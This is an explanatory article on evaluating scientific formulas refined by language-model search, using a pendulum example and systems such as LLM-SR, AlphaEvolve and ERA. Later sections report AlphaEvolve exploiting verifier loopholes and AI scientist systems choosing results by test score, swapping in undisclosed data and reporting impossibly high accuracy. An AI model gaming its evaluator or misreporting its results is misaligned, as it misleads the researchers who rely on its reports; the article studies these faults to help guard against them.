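# Judging scientific formulas refined by language models: empirical fit, derivation and trust

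## What it means for a refinement to fit and what it means to derive it

Refining a scientific formula means changing an established one so that its predictions come closer to measurements. Scientists did this by hand for centuries. They later used programs such as BACON, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes as an early search for equations that fit numerical data. The task is now called symbolic regression, an automatic search for both the structure and the constants of a formula. In the newest version, a language model proposes changed formulas or programs, a second program scores each against data, and the search keeps the best.

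The highest-scoring refinement may predict better than the original formula even though nobody can derive it from the theory behind that formula. Someone then has to decide whether to use it. *AutoSR* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes the aim of discovery from data as finding a relation that stays useful beyond the observed sample, but a close fit to the sample does not guarantee that.

The base theory is the established model, including its assumptions, from which the work starts. A refinement is a changed or added term, coefficient or procedure meant to improve the base theory's predictions. A candidate is any formula or program that a search proposes. The score is the number that the search optimizes, often the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. Empirical fit, or fit, is how closely a formula's predictions match data, as measured by a stated score. A derivation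 is a chain of valid steps from stated assumptions to the formula. A formula is derivable if it has a derivation from the base theory, with any extra assumptions stated.

### A pendulum and three corrections

A pendulum of length L swings from rest at an angle θ to the vertical. Its period T is the time it takes to swing across and back. The base theory gives

T0 = 2π√(L/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle does not appear, because the theory replaces sin θ by θ (in radians, where 180° is π), and the two are nearly equal only for small swings. According to Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, the release angle must stay below 7° if the error is to stay below 0.1%, the usual error of a stopwatch measurement. At 60° the exact period is 1.073182 times T0, so the base theory falls 6.8% short.

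Suppose an experimenter knows only that the period grows with the angle, and tries the correction T = T0(1 + aθ²). One very precise measurement at 60° settles a. The angle is 1.0472 radians and its square 1.0966, so a = 0.073182 / 1.0966 = 0.0667. The refinement reads

T = T0(1 + 0.0667θ²).

Mechanics also yields a correction without any measurement of periods, as an endless series that begins

T = T0(1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + ...).

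Its first coefficient is 0.0625, close to the fitted 0.0667 but not equal to it.

The third formula comes from two physics teachers. Kidd and Fogg, in *A Simple Formula for the Large-Angle Pendulum Period*, started from the likeness between a pendulum and a weight on a spring. A spring has one stiffness, whereas the corresponding quantity for a pendulum changes during the swing, so they used its value at a single representative angle. They picked that angle by comparing the result with tabled exact values, and half the release angle did well:

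T = T0/√cos(θ/2).

The argument behind this is partly physics and partly fitting. Up to 60° the fitted formula is never more than about 0.12% from the exact period and the cosine formula never more than 0.13%, so a modest set of stopwatch readings could hardly tell them apart. At 150° they differ a great deal. That angle is 2.6180 radians and its square 6.8539, which gives:

- fitted formula: 1 + 0.0667 × 6.8539 = 1.457
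- derived series, cut after θ⁴: 1 + 0.4284 + 0.1682 = 1.597
- cosine formula: cos 75° = 0.2588, whose square root is 0.5087, and 1/0.5087 = 1.966

The exact ratio is 1.762. The fitted formula is 17% too low, the shortened series 9% too low and the cosine formula nearly 12% too high. The table compares these ratios with those at smaller angles. Its exact values come from Kidd and Fogg and from Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*.

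| Release angle | Exact T/T0 | Fitted formula | Series to θ⁴ | Cosine formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.0183 | 1.0174 | 1.0175 |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 1.0731 | 1.0728 | 1.0746 |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 1.1646 | 1.1760 | 1.1892 |
| 120° | 1.3729 | 1.2926 | 1.3431 | 1.4142 |
| 150° | 1.7622 | 1.4572 | 1.5966 | 1.9656 |

As the amplitude approaches 180°, the true period grows without limit, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright never comes down. The fitted formula gives a ratio of only 1.658 at 180°, and any truncated series also gives a finite value. Only the cosine formula grows without limit, because cos 90° is zero. But a formula that behaves correctly at a limit can still predict badly on the way there. The cosine formula grows much too fast, giving 10.7 at 179°, where the exact ratio is 3.90.

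Two kinds of test catch different faults in such formulas. A held-out test uses data that the experimenter kept out of the search. An out-of-range test uses conditions beyond those the search data covered. If a search used other angles up to 60°, readings at 20°, 40° and 50° would make reasonable held-out data. The fitted formula would pass that test, but it fails at 150°, which is out of range.

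Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, ran almost this experiment on a simulated pendulum. They trained three methods to predict its motion from 1,000 slightly noisy points, with angles and angular velocities between −2 and 2, and tested each method inside that range and out to twice its width. All three had errors about the size of the noise inside the range. Outside it, a standard neural network and a support vector regression (another general-purpose curve-fitting method) predicted badly, while the third method, which had found the actual sine function, still predicted well. They point out that checks on ordinary held-out data measure only how well a method fills in between known points.

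Overfitting is a different fault, in which a formula fits chance features of its data and the improvement in fit disappears on new data. A formula with six free coefficients can pass exactly through six stopwatch readings, including their timing errors, and then miss a seventh reading taken at an angle between the others. Testing on held-out data exposes this. The fitted pendulum formula is not overfitted, since it has only one coefficient, taken from an accurate value. It fails at 150° because its shape is wrong for large swings, and more data below 60° would not fix that.

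### What the derivation adds

The series is derived from conservation of energy. *Approximations for the period of the simple pendulum* (Carvalhaes and Suppes, 2008) assumes a single particle on a rigid, weightless rod, swinging in one vertical plane without friction or a driving force. The base theory makes the same assumptions but also replaces sin θ with θ, which the derivation of the series does not.

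The height that the weight has lost since its release fixes its speed at every angle. Dividing each small stretch of the arc by the speed there gives the time spent on it, and adding these times over a quarter of the swing gives a quarter of the period. No formula in elementary functions expresses the sum exactly. Gatland expands it in powers of x = sin(θ/2):

T/T0 = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + ...

The nth coefficient is the one before it times (1 − 1/(2n))², so the first is (1/2)² = 1/4 and the second is (3/4)² × 1/4 = 9/64. In terms of θ, x² = θ²/4 − θ⁴/48 + ..., so the x² term contributes θ²/16 − θ⁴/192 and the x⁴ term contributes 9θ⁴/1024. The coefficient of θ⁴ is therefore 9/1024 − 1/192 = 27/3072 − 16/3072 = 11/3072.

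A short calculation from Trinity College, Cambridge, derives the same coefficient, 1/16, from the equation of motion. It replaces sin θ by θ − θ³/6, assumes the swing is close to a sine wave in time, and finds that the square of the frequency drops by the fraction θ²/8, which lengthens the period by the fraction θ²/16. Neither derivation uses a measured period.

The fitted coefficient, by contrast, depends on the angle at which the experimenter measured. Gatland's exact values give 0.0635 for a fit at 30°, 0.0667 at 60° and 0.0731 at 90°. At 60° the single coefficient combines the contributions of all the terms in the series, with 0.0625 from θ², about 0.0039 from θ⁴ and 0.0003 from the rest. Those proportions are right only at 60°. Each derived coefficient has a separate meaning, and 1/16 is the first effect of the difference between sin θ and θ.

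A derivation can also bound the error. All the terms in Gatland's series are positive, so stopping early always gives too short a period. The coefficients shrink from term to term, so treating all the later coefficients as equal to the last one kept gives too long a period. The exact period lies between these two limits. With terms up to x⁴, the limits are 1.0713 and 1.0742 at 60°. At 150° they are 1.356 and 3.061, so far apart that the user can see more terms are needed without knowing the exact answer. Gatland notes that the error of compact formulas such as the cosine one has to be found by comparison with better calculations or tables.

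The assumptions determine the range over which a formula holds. The energy argument and the full series hold for every release angle below 180°, but a shortened series is good only where its error is small enough for the purpose. Near 180°, that can require a very large number of terms. Carvalhaes and Suppes report that at 179°, a series cut off at order 500 is still more than 20% off.

They use a quicker method, which also supplies a derivation for the cosine formula. It starts with the numbers 1 and cos(θ/2) and repeatedly replaces them with their ordinary average and the square root of their product until the two agree. The exact period is T0 divided by the final number. The first square root is √cos(θ/2), so the cosine formula comes from the first step of an exact procedure. At every step the square root lies below the final number and the average lies above it, so the cosine formula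 always overestimates the period, while dividing T0 by the first average always underestimates it. At 150° the first step puts the ratio of the period to T0 between 1.589 and 1.966, and the second puts it between 1.757 and 1.767. The derivation doesn't change the cosine formula's predictions, but its user now knows the direction of its error, a bound on that error and a way to reduce it.

A valid derivation does not protect against a false assumption. T0 follows validly from sin θ = θ, yet at 150° it is 43% below the true period. The exact formula's assumptions can fail too. In two earlier sets of stopwatch data that Lima and Arun examined, the measured periods at angles above 35° were consistently too long, which they attributed to air resistance. Kidd and Fogg gave up on their first apparatus, a ball on a light thread, partly because the thread stretched. A coefficient fitted to the swings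 slowed by air might well have matched those pendulums better than the exact formula, but its predictions for every other laboratory would then have included the air resistance of one. As King says of mathematics done by machines, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model, but only experiment can show that the model describes the physical world.

### Real, general, explained

People who praise or doubt a refinement often fail to separate three questions: whether the gain is real, whether it will hold elsewhere, and whether anyone can explain it.

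A gain is real if the refinement still beats the base theory on data that played no part in choosing it, by more than noise or luck would produce. The fitted pendulum formula meets that standard. At 45°, an angle its author never used, the base theory's period is 3.8% too short and the fitted formula's is 0.1% too long. Many apparent gains fail this test. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) describes an excess of photon pairs seen at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015. Its local significance was 3.9 standard deviations, far above the threshold used in most sciences, but it disappeared with more data.

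Whether a real gain holds elsewhere depends on which other cases are considered. A clockmaker whose pendulum never swings past 60° can safely use the fitted formula, even though it fails at 150°. Someone who studies a rigid rod swinging almost to the top needs another formula. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend splitting data along physical lines, by energy or by experiment, to test whether a model follows an underlying law. A random split mostly shows whether the model has memorised its data.

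A derivation explains a formula, but a derived formula can still be less accurate than a fitted one. The derivation accounts for every part of T0(1 + θ²/16), which is the derived formula cut off after its first correction. The fitted formula, which has no such explanation, is closer to the true value at every angle from 45° upwards. At 150°, for example, the fitted formula gives 1.457 and the truncated one gives 1.428. Some formulas are accurate over a wide range but remain underived for decades, as Kepler's laws did before Newton.

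Good predictions also cannot establish whether a model explains what it predicts. King gives three reasons why a model may predict accurately: it has identified a genuine causal structure, it has captured a stable correlation that nobody understands, or it has exploited an accident of its training data. Tests on more data of the same kind may not show which reason applies. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model can pass every available test of fit and still produce the right numbers through the wrong mechanism.

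A derivation does bear on the second question, because its assumptions show where to expect errors, such as with a cord that stretches, a light bob in thick air, or a wide swing if the derivation approximates sin θ as θ. When a formula is supported only by its fit, the user has to find these cases by testing.

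## Setting up the search and choosing what it rewards

A search that uses a language model normally returns a formula supported only by its fit to the data. Before the search starts, the user chooses the score, the starting formula and the forms that candidates may take. Those choices largely determine what kind of formula the search returns.

### How one round works

LLM-SR (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) represents every candidate equation as a short Python function. One round of its search runs as follows.

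1. The system writes a prompt. It tells the language model to complete a function while considering what the variables mean physically. It also contains a description of the problem, the code that computes the score, and some earlier candidates as examples.
2. The language model returns a batch of new functions. Each one is a skeleton, which fixes the structure of a formula but leaves its constants open.
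3. The system runs each skeleton and discards any that crash or exceed a time limit.
4. A standard numerical optimizer finds the constants that bring each remaining skeleton closest to the data.
5. The system computes the score, which is the mean squared error with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
6. Candidates that beat the current best go into a store, and the next prompt takes its examples from there.

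The store is divided into several "islands" that develop independently, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random, then picks a group of candidates with score s, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ). When τ is small, it mostly picks the groups with the best scores. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

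For the pendulum, the first prompt could contain the base theory, T = T0. Suppose the data are the exact periods at 30° and 60°. The base theory is off by 1.74% and 7.32% of T0, so its mean squared error is (1.74² + 7.32²)/2 = 28.3, in squared percentage points. The language model might return the skeleton T0(1 + aθ²). The optimizer would set a to 0.0665, which would lower the error to 0.0037, and later prompts would include this candidate as an example.

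AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to larger programs. According to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, it can change whole files of up to hundreds of lines, so a candidate may be an entire algorithm. The user normally supplies the evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns its score. The user also writes a problem statement and an initial program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the store, and that the system also maintains variety in properties such as program length.

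Google's system for writing "empirical software" has the broadest aim. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) define the term in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* as software designed to maximize a measurable quality score, and their examples include weather models and protein structure prediction. Nature published the work on 19 May 2026, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced it in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, using the system's new name, ERA.

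ERA keeps every candidate it has run. The next one to change is the one with the largest value of

R + c√N / (M(1 + V)).

R is the candidate's rank by score (higher for better candidates), and M is the number of candidates so far. V counts the candidate and all its descendants, N is the sum of V over all candidates, and c is a constant, which the team set to 1. The second term shrinks as V grows, so the search sometimes returns to a mediocre candidate with few descendants.

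This feedback seems to help. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with taking the best of many independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although some margins were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Why the loop does not ask for a derivation

Language models train on scientific texts, so the formulas they propose often resemble known science. In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, describing the problem and its variables in ordinary language was vital to the system's success. This knowledge affects which formulas the model proposes, but the search uses a score to decide which ones to keep. If the score is mean squared error, it doesn't account for whether a formula follows from a theory.

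The table compares four corrections to the pendulum's base theory. The errors use the same two exact periods, at 30° and 60°.

| Factor multiplying T0 | Mean squared error | Value at 150° (exact 1.762) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base theory) | 28.3 | 1 |
| 1 + θ²/16 (derived) | 0.108 | 1.428 |
| 1/√cos(θ/2) | 0.0097 | 1.966 |
| 1 + 0.0665θ² (fitted) | 0.0037 | 1.456 |

The search would keep the fitted formula. Even if the language model recalled the coefficient 1/16 from a mechanics textbook, LLM-SR would treat it as a constant to fit, and the optimizer would move it from 0.0625 to 0.0665. The cosine formula is closer to the true value at 150°, but the score uses no data from that angle.

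A better skeleton can bring the search nearer to the theory. With an added term bθ⁴, the optimizer can match both periods exactly, using a = 0.0624 and b = 0.0039, while the derived values are 0.0625 and 0.0036. The agreement is close because the data have no noise and the skeleton has the same form as the true series. Any other two-constant formula that passed through both points would have scored the same.

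A proof requires a separate step. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for certain sets of points. The researchers then gave it to Deep Think, another AI system, which proved the construction correct and derived a formula for its size.

Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimizing predictive models from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. A referee wrote in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the generated methods may lack the arguments needed to justify their correctness. Another referee doubted that the system did science. The team responded with a case from theoretical astrophysics in which ERA found an exact formula for the radiation spectrum of cosmic strings. The score in that case measured how closely each proposed formula matched numerical calculations at random parameter values. Such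 agreement is good evidence for an exact formula, but it is not a derivation.

### One score, several scores and complexity

With a single score, the search can rank any two candidates, and the user doesn't have to choose among the winners. But if that score is an average, it can hide losses. One of ERA's tasks was to merge gene-activity data on single cells from different laboratories, removing differences between laboratories while keeping the biological ones. The score averaged 13 metrics over six datasets. ERA's best method, a reworking of an existing one called BBKNN, scored 14% higher than the best published method but did worse than BBKNN on two of the 13 metrics.

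A referee in the *Peer Review File* raised a more basic objection, that this benchmark's cell labels come partly from other models and that merging data across patients probably removes some real biological differences. A method could therefore score higher by removing differences that a biologist wants to keep.

The search can instead keep several scores separate and return a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every score. The user can then choose among them after seeing how much improving one score worsens the others.

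In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with AlphaEvolve. They looked for programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, using 129,087 choices by 411 people and matching games played by language models. They scored each program on predictive accuracy and on Halstead effort, a software measure of how hard a program is to understand. To measure accuracy, they fitted the program's constants to half of the data, tested the fitted program on the other half, then swapped the halves.

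Halstead effort depends on counts of operators (such as + and ×) and operands (such as variables and numbers). In its standard form it is

(n1/2) × (N2/n2) × (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2),

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N1 and N2 are the total numbers of times they occur. The expression 1 + a×θ×θ has two distinct operators, which occur three times, and three distinct operands, which occur four times. Its effort is therefore 1 × 4/3 × 7 × log2 5 = 21.7. The version with the θ⁴ term, written out in the same way, comes to 98.9 and the cosine formula to 27.1.

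On the two-point pendulum data, both fitted formulas would be on the frontier, one because it is simpler and the other because it is more accurate. The cosine formula would be excluded because the simpler fitted formula beats it on both scores, even though only the cosine formula has the right limit at 180°.

A complexity score is still useful because it removes terms that add almost nothing to the fit and leaves a formula that a person can read and test. Wang and colleagues wanted their programs to be readable but caution that a program selected for prediction "may not correspond to actual causal mechanisms of behavior".

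They did not use the Bayesian information criterion, a common statistical penalty, because it depends on the number of fitted constants and the number of data points. Both were the same for every program in their search, so the criterion could not have separated a short program from a convoluted one. Anyone who adds a penalty should check that it varies among the candidates. LLM-SR's score has no complexity penalty, and program length affects only the choice of examples for the next prompt.

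### Physics in the score

A user can also reward agreement with a known law. *Evolutionary Algorithm-Guided LLMs for Physics-Informed Neural Network Design* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the score omits this agreement. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. Training reduces the equation residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, along with any errors at the boundaries and the starting time. The result depends heavily on design choices such as the network's size and the number of points at which training checks the equation. In the experiment, a language model proposed these designs, so the candidates were networks rather than formulas, but the loop was of the same kind.

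They used one equation, u_tt = 4u_xx, which describes waves on a string with fixed ends. The left side is the second derivative in time and the right side is four times the second derivative in position. For the starting shape they chose, the exact solution is the sum of a slow wave and a faster one half as high:

u = sin(πx)cos(2πt) + 0.5 sin(4πx)cos(8πt).

The score was the mean squared error against this solution on a 32 × 32 grid. The team ran the search twice with different random seeds. Each run had ten generations of three networks, for 60 networks in all, and each network trained for 10,000 steps.

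The language model had to supply an explanation and a predicted improvement with every proposal. The predicted improvement carried 40% of the weight in choosing which proposals to train, and the mere presence of an explanation carried 5%. The system then chose which trained networks to keep based on their measured results and how much their designs differed from the others.

| Run | Lowest error in first generation | Lowest error at end | Reduction | Equation residual of final best |
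|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.0657 | 0.0637 | 2.97% | 0.109 |
| Seed 1 | 0.0652 | 0.0030 | 95.38% | 8.12 |

Most of the stronger run's gain came late, from widening the network from 64 to 256 units and then doubling the number of points used to check the equation during training. Its final network had about 1/21 the error of the other run's, but about 75 times the residual.

This can happen because second derivatives magnify small ripples. Suppose a network's output has a false ripple of height 0.01, with five full waves along the string. The ripple adds only about 0.00005 to the mean squared error, but its second derivative in position reaches 0.01 × (10π)² = 9.9, which the equation multiplies by four.

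A small residual does not guarantee an accurate solution either. A network that reproduced the slow wave but missed the fast wave entirely would satisfy the equation exactly, yet have a mean squared error of 0.0625. The best network in the weaker run had an error of 0.0637, so it may have learned little more than the slow wave.

Yang and colleagues suggest either limiting the residual or keeping a frontier of error and residual. A third option is to add the two, as error + λ × residual, but the result then depends heavily on λ. A search that included both of these networks would have selected the seed 1 network for any λ below about 0.0076 and the seed 0 network for any λ above it. Typical errors were 45% of the size of the solution for the seed 0 network and 10% for the seed 1 network, so a heavy penalty would have selected a network that satisfies the equation but gives the wrong answer.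 A frontier would at least have shown the user both problems.

The experiment is small, covering one equation with a known solution, two seeds and one language model, and it does not compare the method with random search or other standard methods. A program fault left two generations of the stronger run one network short each. The team trained two replacements, neither of which changed the best result, and say a clean rerun is needed before anyone treats the figures as a benchmark. The 95.38% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well such searches work in general. The finding of a mismatch between error and residual is more secure, since one example is enough to show that it can happen.

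### Limits on form and the choice of starting point

A hard constraint rejects every candidate that violates it, whatever its score. The stronger run in the wave experiment used one, transforming the network's output so that it satisfied the boundary and starting conditions exactly. The network's errors on those conditions were essentially zero, but the constraint did not enforce the equation in the rest of the domain.

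For the pendulum, a user could require the correction to equal 1 at θ = 0 and to be the same for swings to the left and to the right. Both fitted formulas meet those conditions. Also requiring the period to grow without limit as θ approaches 180° would exclude them and admit the cosine formula. The risk is imposing a constraint that is wrong for the system being studied. For example, requiring the swing to conserve energy would exclude every formula that allows for air resistance.

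Constraints can also make the result easier to read. Aygün and colleagues restricted one forecasting search to basic programming libraries and asked for a single method that would work on many kinds of data. The search produced a method that adds up recognizable parts, including a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effect of holidays, so a forecaster can inspect each part separately.

The starting point may be weak or strong. LLM-SR starts from a simple linear formula, so nobody has to supply prior knowledge by hand. Wang and colleagues started from a program that gives rock, paper and scissors equal probability, as game theory prescribes. A weak start doesn't tie the search to one existing idea, but beating it proves little. For instance, the 95.38% improvement in the wave experiment is over the language model's own first proposals, not an expert's design.

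A strong starting point sets a harder standard and often gives better results. For the single-cell task, Aygün and colleagues put summaries of nine published methods into the prompts, one method per search, and ERA's versions beat eight of the originals. When they asked ERA to combine pairs of methods, 24 of the 55 combinations beat both methods in the pair. Without any advice, ERA produced something close to an existing method, although its version still scored higher than the published ones.

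Advice also limits where the search goes. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of an expert's suggestion while keeping its main idea. This is mostly an advantage for someone refining an established theory. If the search starts from the base theory and may only add terms, the user can see exactly what has changed and try to derive each new term. But if the base theory has the wrong structure, such a search will patch it when it needs replacing.

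### Evaluators with loopholes

A search will also exploit mistakes in the code that computes the score. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One cause was a verifier that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function. For example, a function that must be positive everywhere can pass such a test while dipping below zero between the points. In other cases the search drifted towards trivial solutions that the verifier did not exclude.

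A score can be correct and still give the search too little guidance. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of contacts, but this does not change as two cylinders move closer together until they touch. Georgiev and colleagues used a score that depends on the distances between the cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

Some loopholes come from the data. ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, with a score that rewards both accuracy and well-judged uncertainty. A referee in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that in some phases of the epidemic, a forecaster could raise this score considerably by always predicting the same low number with great confidence. The referee asked for plots of the forecasts against actual admissions, and the team added them. Plotting the winning candidate's predictions against the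 data is an easy precaution for any search.

Users seldom get the score right on the first attempt. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The ERA team told their referees that revising the score is a normal part of scientific work, needed whenever a solution maximizes the score but misses the scientific aim. A record of those revisions should accompany the final formula, because each new run adds candidates and makes it more likely that one scores highest by luck.

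## Checking that the improvement is not luck or extra parameters

The formula that wins a long search has two advantages over the base theory that may not reflect scientific merit. It is the best of many attempts, so some of its lead is luck, and it usually has more adjustable constants. Short calculations give rough estimates of both effects.

### The best of many candidates

Any score computed from limited data contains noise, since another set of measurements would have given a slightly different score. Suppose 1,000 candidate formulas are equally good, and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1%. The top scorer will then look about 3.2% better than average, though its expected lead on new data is zero.

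| Candidates | Expected lead, independent noise | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

In a real search, noise that raises one candidate's score tends to raise the others, because the search scores every candidate on the same data and many candidates are small edits of one another. If the noise in every pair of scores has correlation ρ, a fraction ρ of its variance is shared by all the scores and the remaining 1 − ρ is separate for each. The shared part moves all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. The expected lead is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent noise, or 0.32 times when ρ is 0.9.

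Correlated candidates usually form clusters. If the 1,000 candidates are ten designs with 100 near-copies each, the lead from luck will be close to the 1.5% for ten independent candidates. Using the full count overestimates that lead, which is the safer mistake when the correlations are unknown.

The relevant noise is in the difference between the candidate's score and the base theory's. The user can estimate it by drawing data points at random with replacement, recomputing both scores, repeating this a few hundred times, and taking the standard deviation of the difference. This works only if the data contain many independent points, so it is of little help when a search scores everything on one simulation, as MadEvolve did.

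Candidates usually differ in quality, so the winner's lead reflects both quality and luck. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5% and the noise is still 1%. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12%, so the best of 1,000 will lead the average by about 3.6%. Only 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the variance comes from differences in true quality, so the winner's expected lead on new data is about 0.7%.

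### The charge for extra constants

Adding constants to a formula nearly always improves its fit to the data used for fitting, even if the constants are meaningless. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, sets a penalty against this. For n data points with normally distributed errors it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n,

where S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better.

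With 200 data points, three extra constants raise the second term by 3 ln 200 = 15.9. The first term has to fall by more than that, so

200 ln(S_new/S_old) < −15.9,

which gives S_new/S_old < e^(−0.0795) = 0.924. The three constants must cut the squared error by about 7.6%.

Adding three useless constants would reduce the error by about 1.5% on average, and the chance of a reduction of at least 7.6% is only about 1 in 840. But that figure assumes the user picked the three terms before seeing the data. If a search tries 1,000 independent sets of three useless terms, the chance that at least one set achieves that reduction is 1 − (1 − 1/840)^1000, or about 70%. The criterion doesn't account for this because it counts only the constants in the final formula, not the structures the search tried and dropped.

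One correction is to add 2 ln M to the penalty, where M is the number of structures tried. This term comes from giving the M structures together the same prior probability as the base theory, so that each gets 1/M of it. With M = 1,000, the added penalty is 13.8, and the required cut in squared error rises from 7.6% to 13.8%. This is probably too strict, because many structures in a real search are near-copies of each other.

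The penalty for extra constants will also be too small if some constants go uncounted or the data points are not independent. A language model may write a number such as 0.0665 directly into its code, where a program that counts adjustable constants will miss it. If the search tried other values for that number, it should be included in k, the count of adjustable constants. If 200 closely spaced readings contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, three constants must reduce the squared error by about 21% to justify their inclusion.

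### How held-out data wear out

Held-out data make a penalty unnecessary as long as they play no part in choosing the formula. A user can easily break this condition by checking the winning formula on the held-out data, disliking the result, changing the prompt or the score, and running the search again. After several rounds, the final formula depends on the held-out data, even though no program fitted a constant to them. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each step depends on earlier results from the same data.

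Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points, each with 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1. Everything was random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. She then built a classifier in which 500 of these attributes voted on the label. It scored over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data.

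A random attribute has a 31.7% chance of being more than one standard deviation from zero in one set, and half that chance of doing so in the other set with the same sign. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, therefore pass by luck. Their average correlation with the held-out labels is only about 0.015, but summing their votes produces a stronger effect. The sum shifts towards the right label by 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6, against a random spread of √500 ≈ 22.4. This shift is about a third of a standard deviation, which gives 63% accuracy.

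Testing many candidates does far less harm if the analyst fixes the list beforehand. If 10,000 classifiers are fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 held-out points, a standard bound gives at least a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within 2.5 percentage points of the true one. The analyst in the experiment also looked at 10,000 correlations, but she used them to build her classifier, and its measured accuracy was off by 13 points. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the data between fitting and testing, would not have prevented this error.

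Their remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. A program keeps the held-out data and answers the analyst's questions about them. If the training and held-out results agree to within a threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the pure-noise experiment. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

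The mathematical guarantee covers a very large number of questions, provided that few of them expose overfitting and that the data points are independent draws from one source. The experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. Their threshold was 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points, which is too coarse to confirm a 2% gain. For most refinements, testing once on fresh data is simpler.

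### When the system picks the result it likes

An automated system can spoil held-out data without its user knowing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out a whole study from hypothesis to written paper. The task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, was newly invented, so no language model could have memorised the answers.

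Both systems use a reward function to choose which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the order of the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. They ran the reward function ten times on each set of candidates, giving 200 choices per condition.

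| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The fall in the first row is not in itself a fault, since a careful scientist might also hesitate over a candidate that does well in training and badly on the test. The second row is harder to defend, because in nearly half of its choices The AI Scientist v2 took the candidate with the worst training and validation results for having the highest test score. A paper would be wrong to report that score as an independent test result.

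The team found no case of either system training on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had made themselves, and did not always disclose this in the paper. In three runs The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, although the team had corrupted enough labels to limit a legitimate result to about 80% or 70%. When the prompt listed the best published result for each benchmark, easy benchmarks rose from 18% to 47% of its choices.

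These faults are hard to see in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them in a collection where half the cases were faulty. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With all three, it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound cases. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. The study covers two systems from 2025, so its percentages may not apply to newer ones, but the case for demanding the logs doesn't depend on the exact figures.

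### A procedure for the final test

A user who controls the search can prevent most of these problems by following a fixed order.

1. Before the search, give part of the data to someone outside the project. Write down the score, the smallest gain worth having, and the competitor, which should be the base theory with its own constants refitted to the search data. Otherwise a new formula may win only because its constants are more recent.
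2. Use the remaining data for the search and for intermediate tests. Expect the intermediate scores to become too favourable.
3. Record every candidate that received a score, including those from abandoned runs and from earlier versions of the score. This total is the number of candidates in the table above and an upper limit on M in the corrected BIC.
4. Repeat the whole search with new random seeds and report every run. In the wave experiment described earlier, one seed gave almost no improvement and the other a large one, so either run alone would have misled. Check also whether the same terms come back, after allowing for formulas that look different but are algebraically the same.
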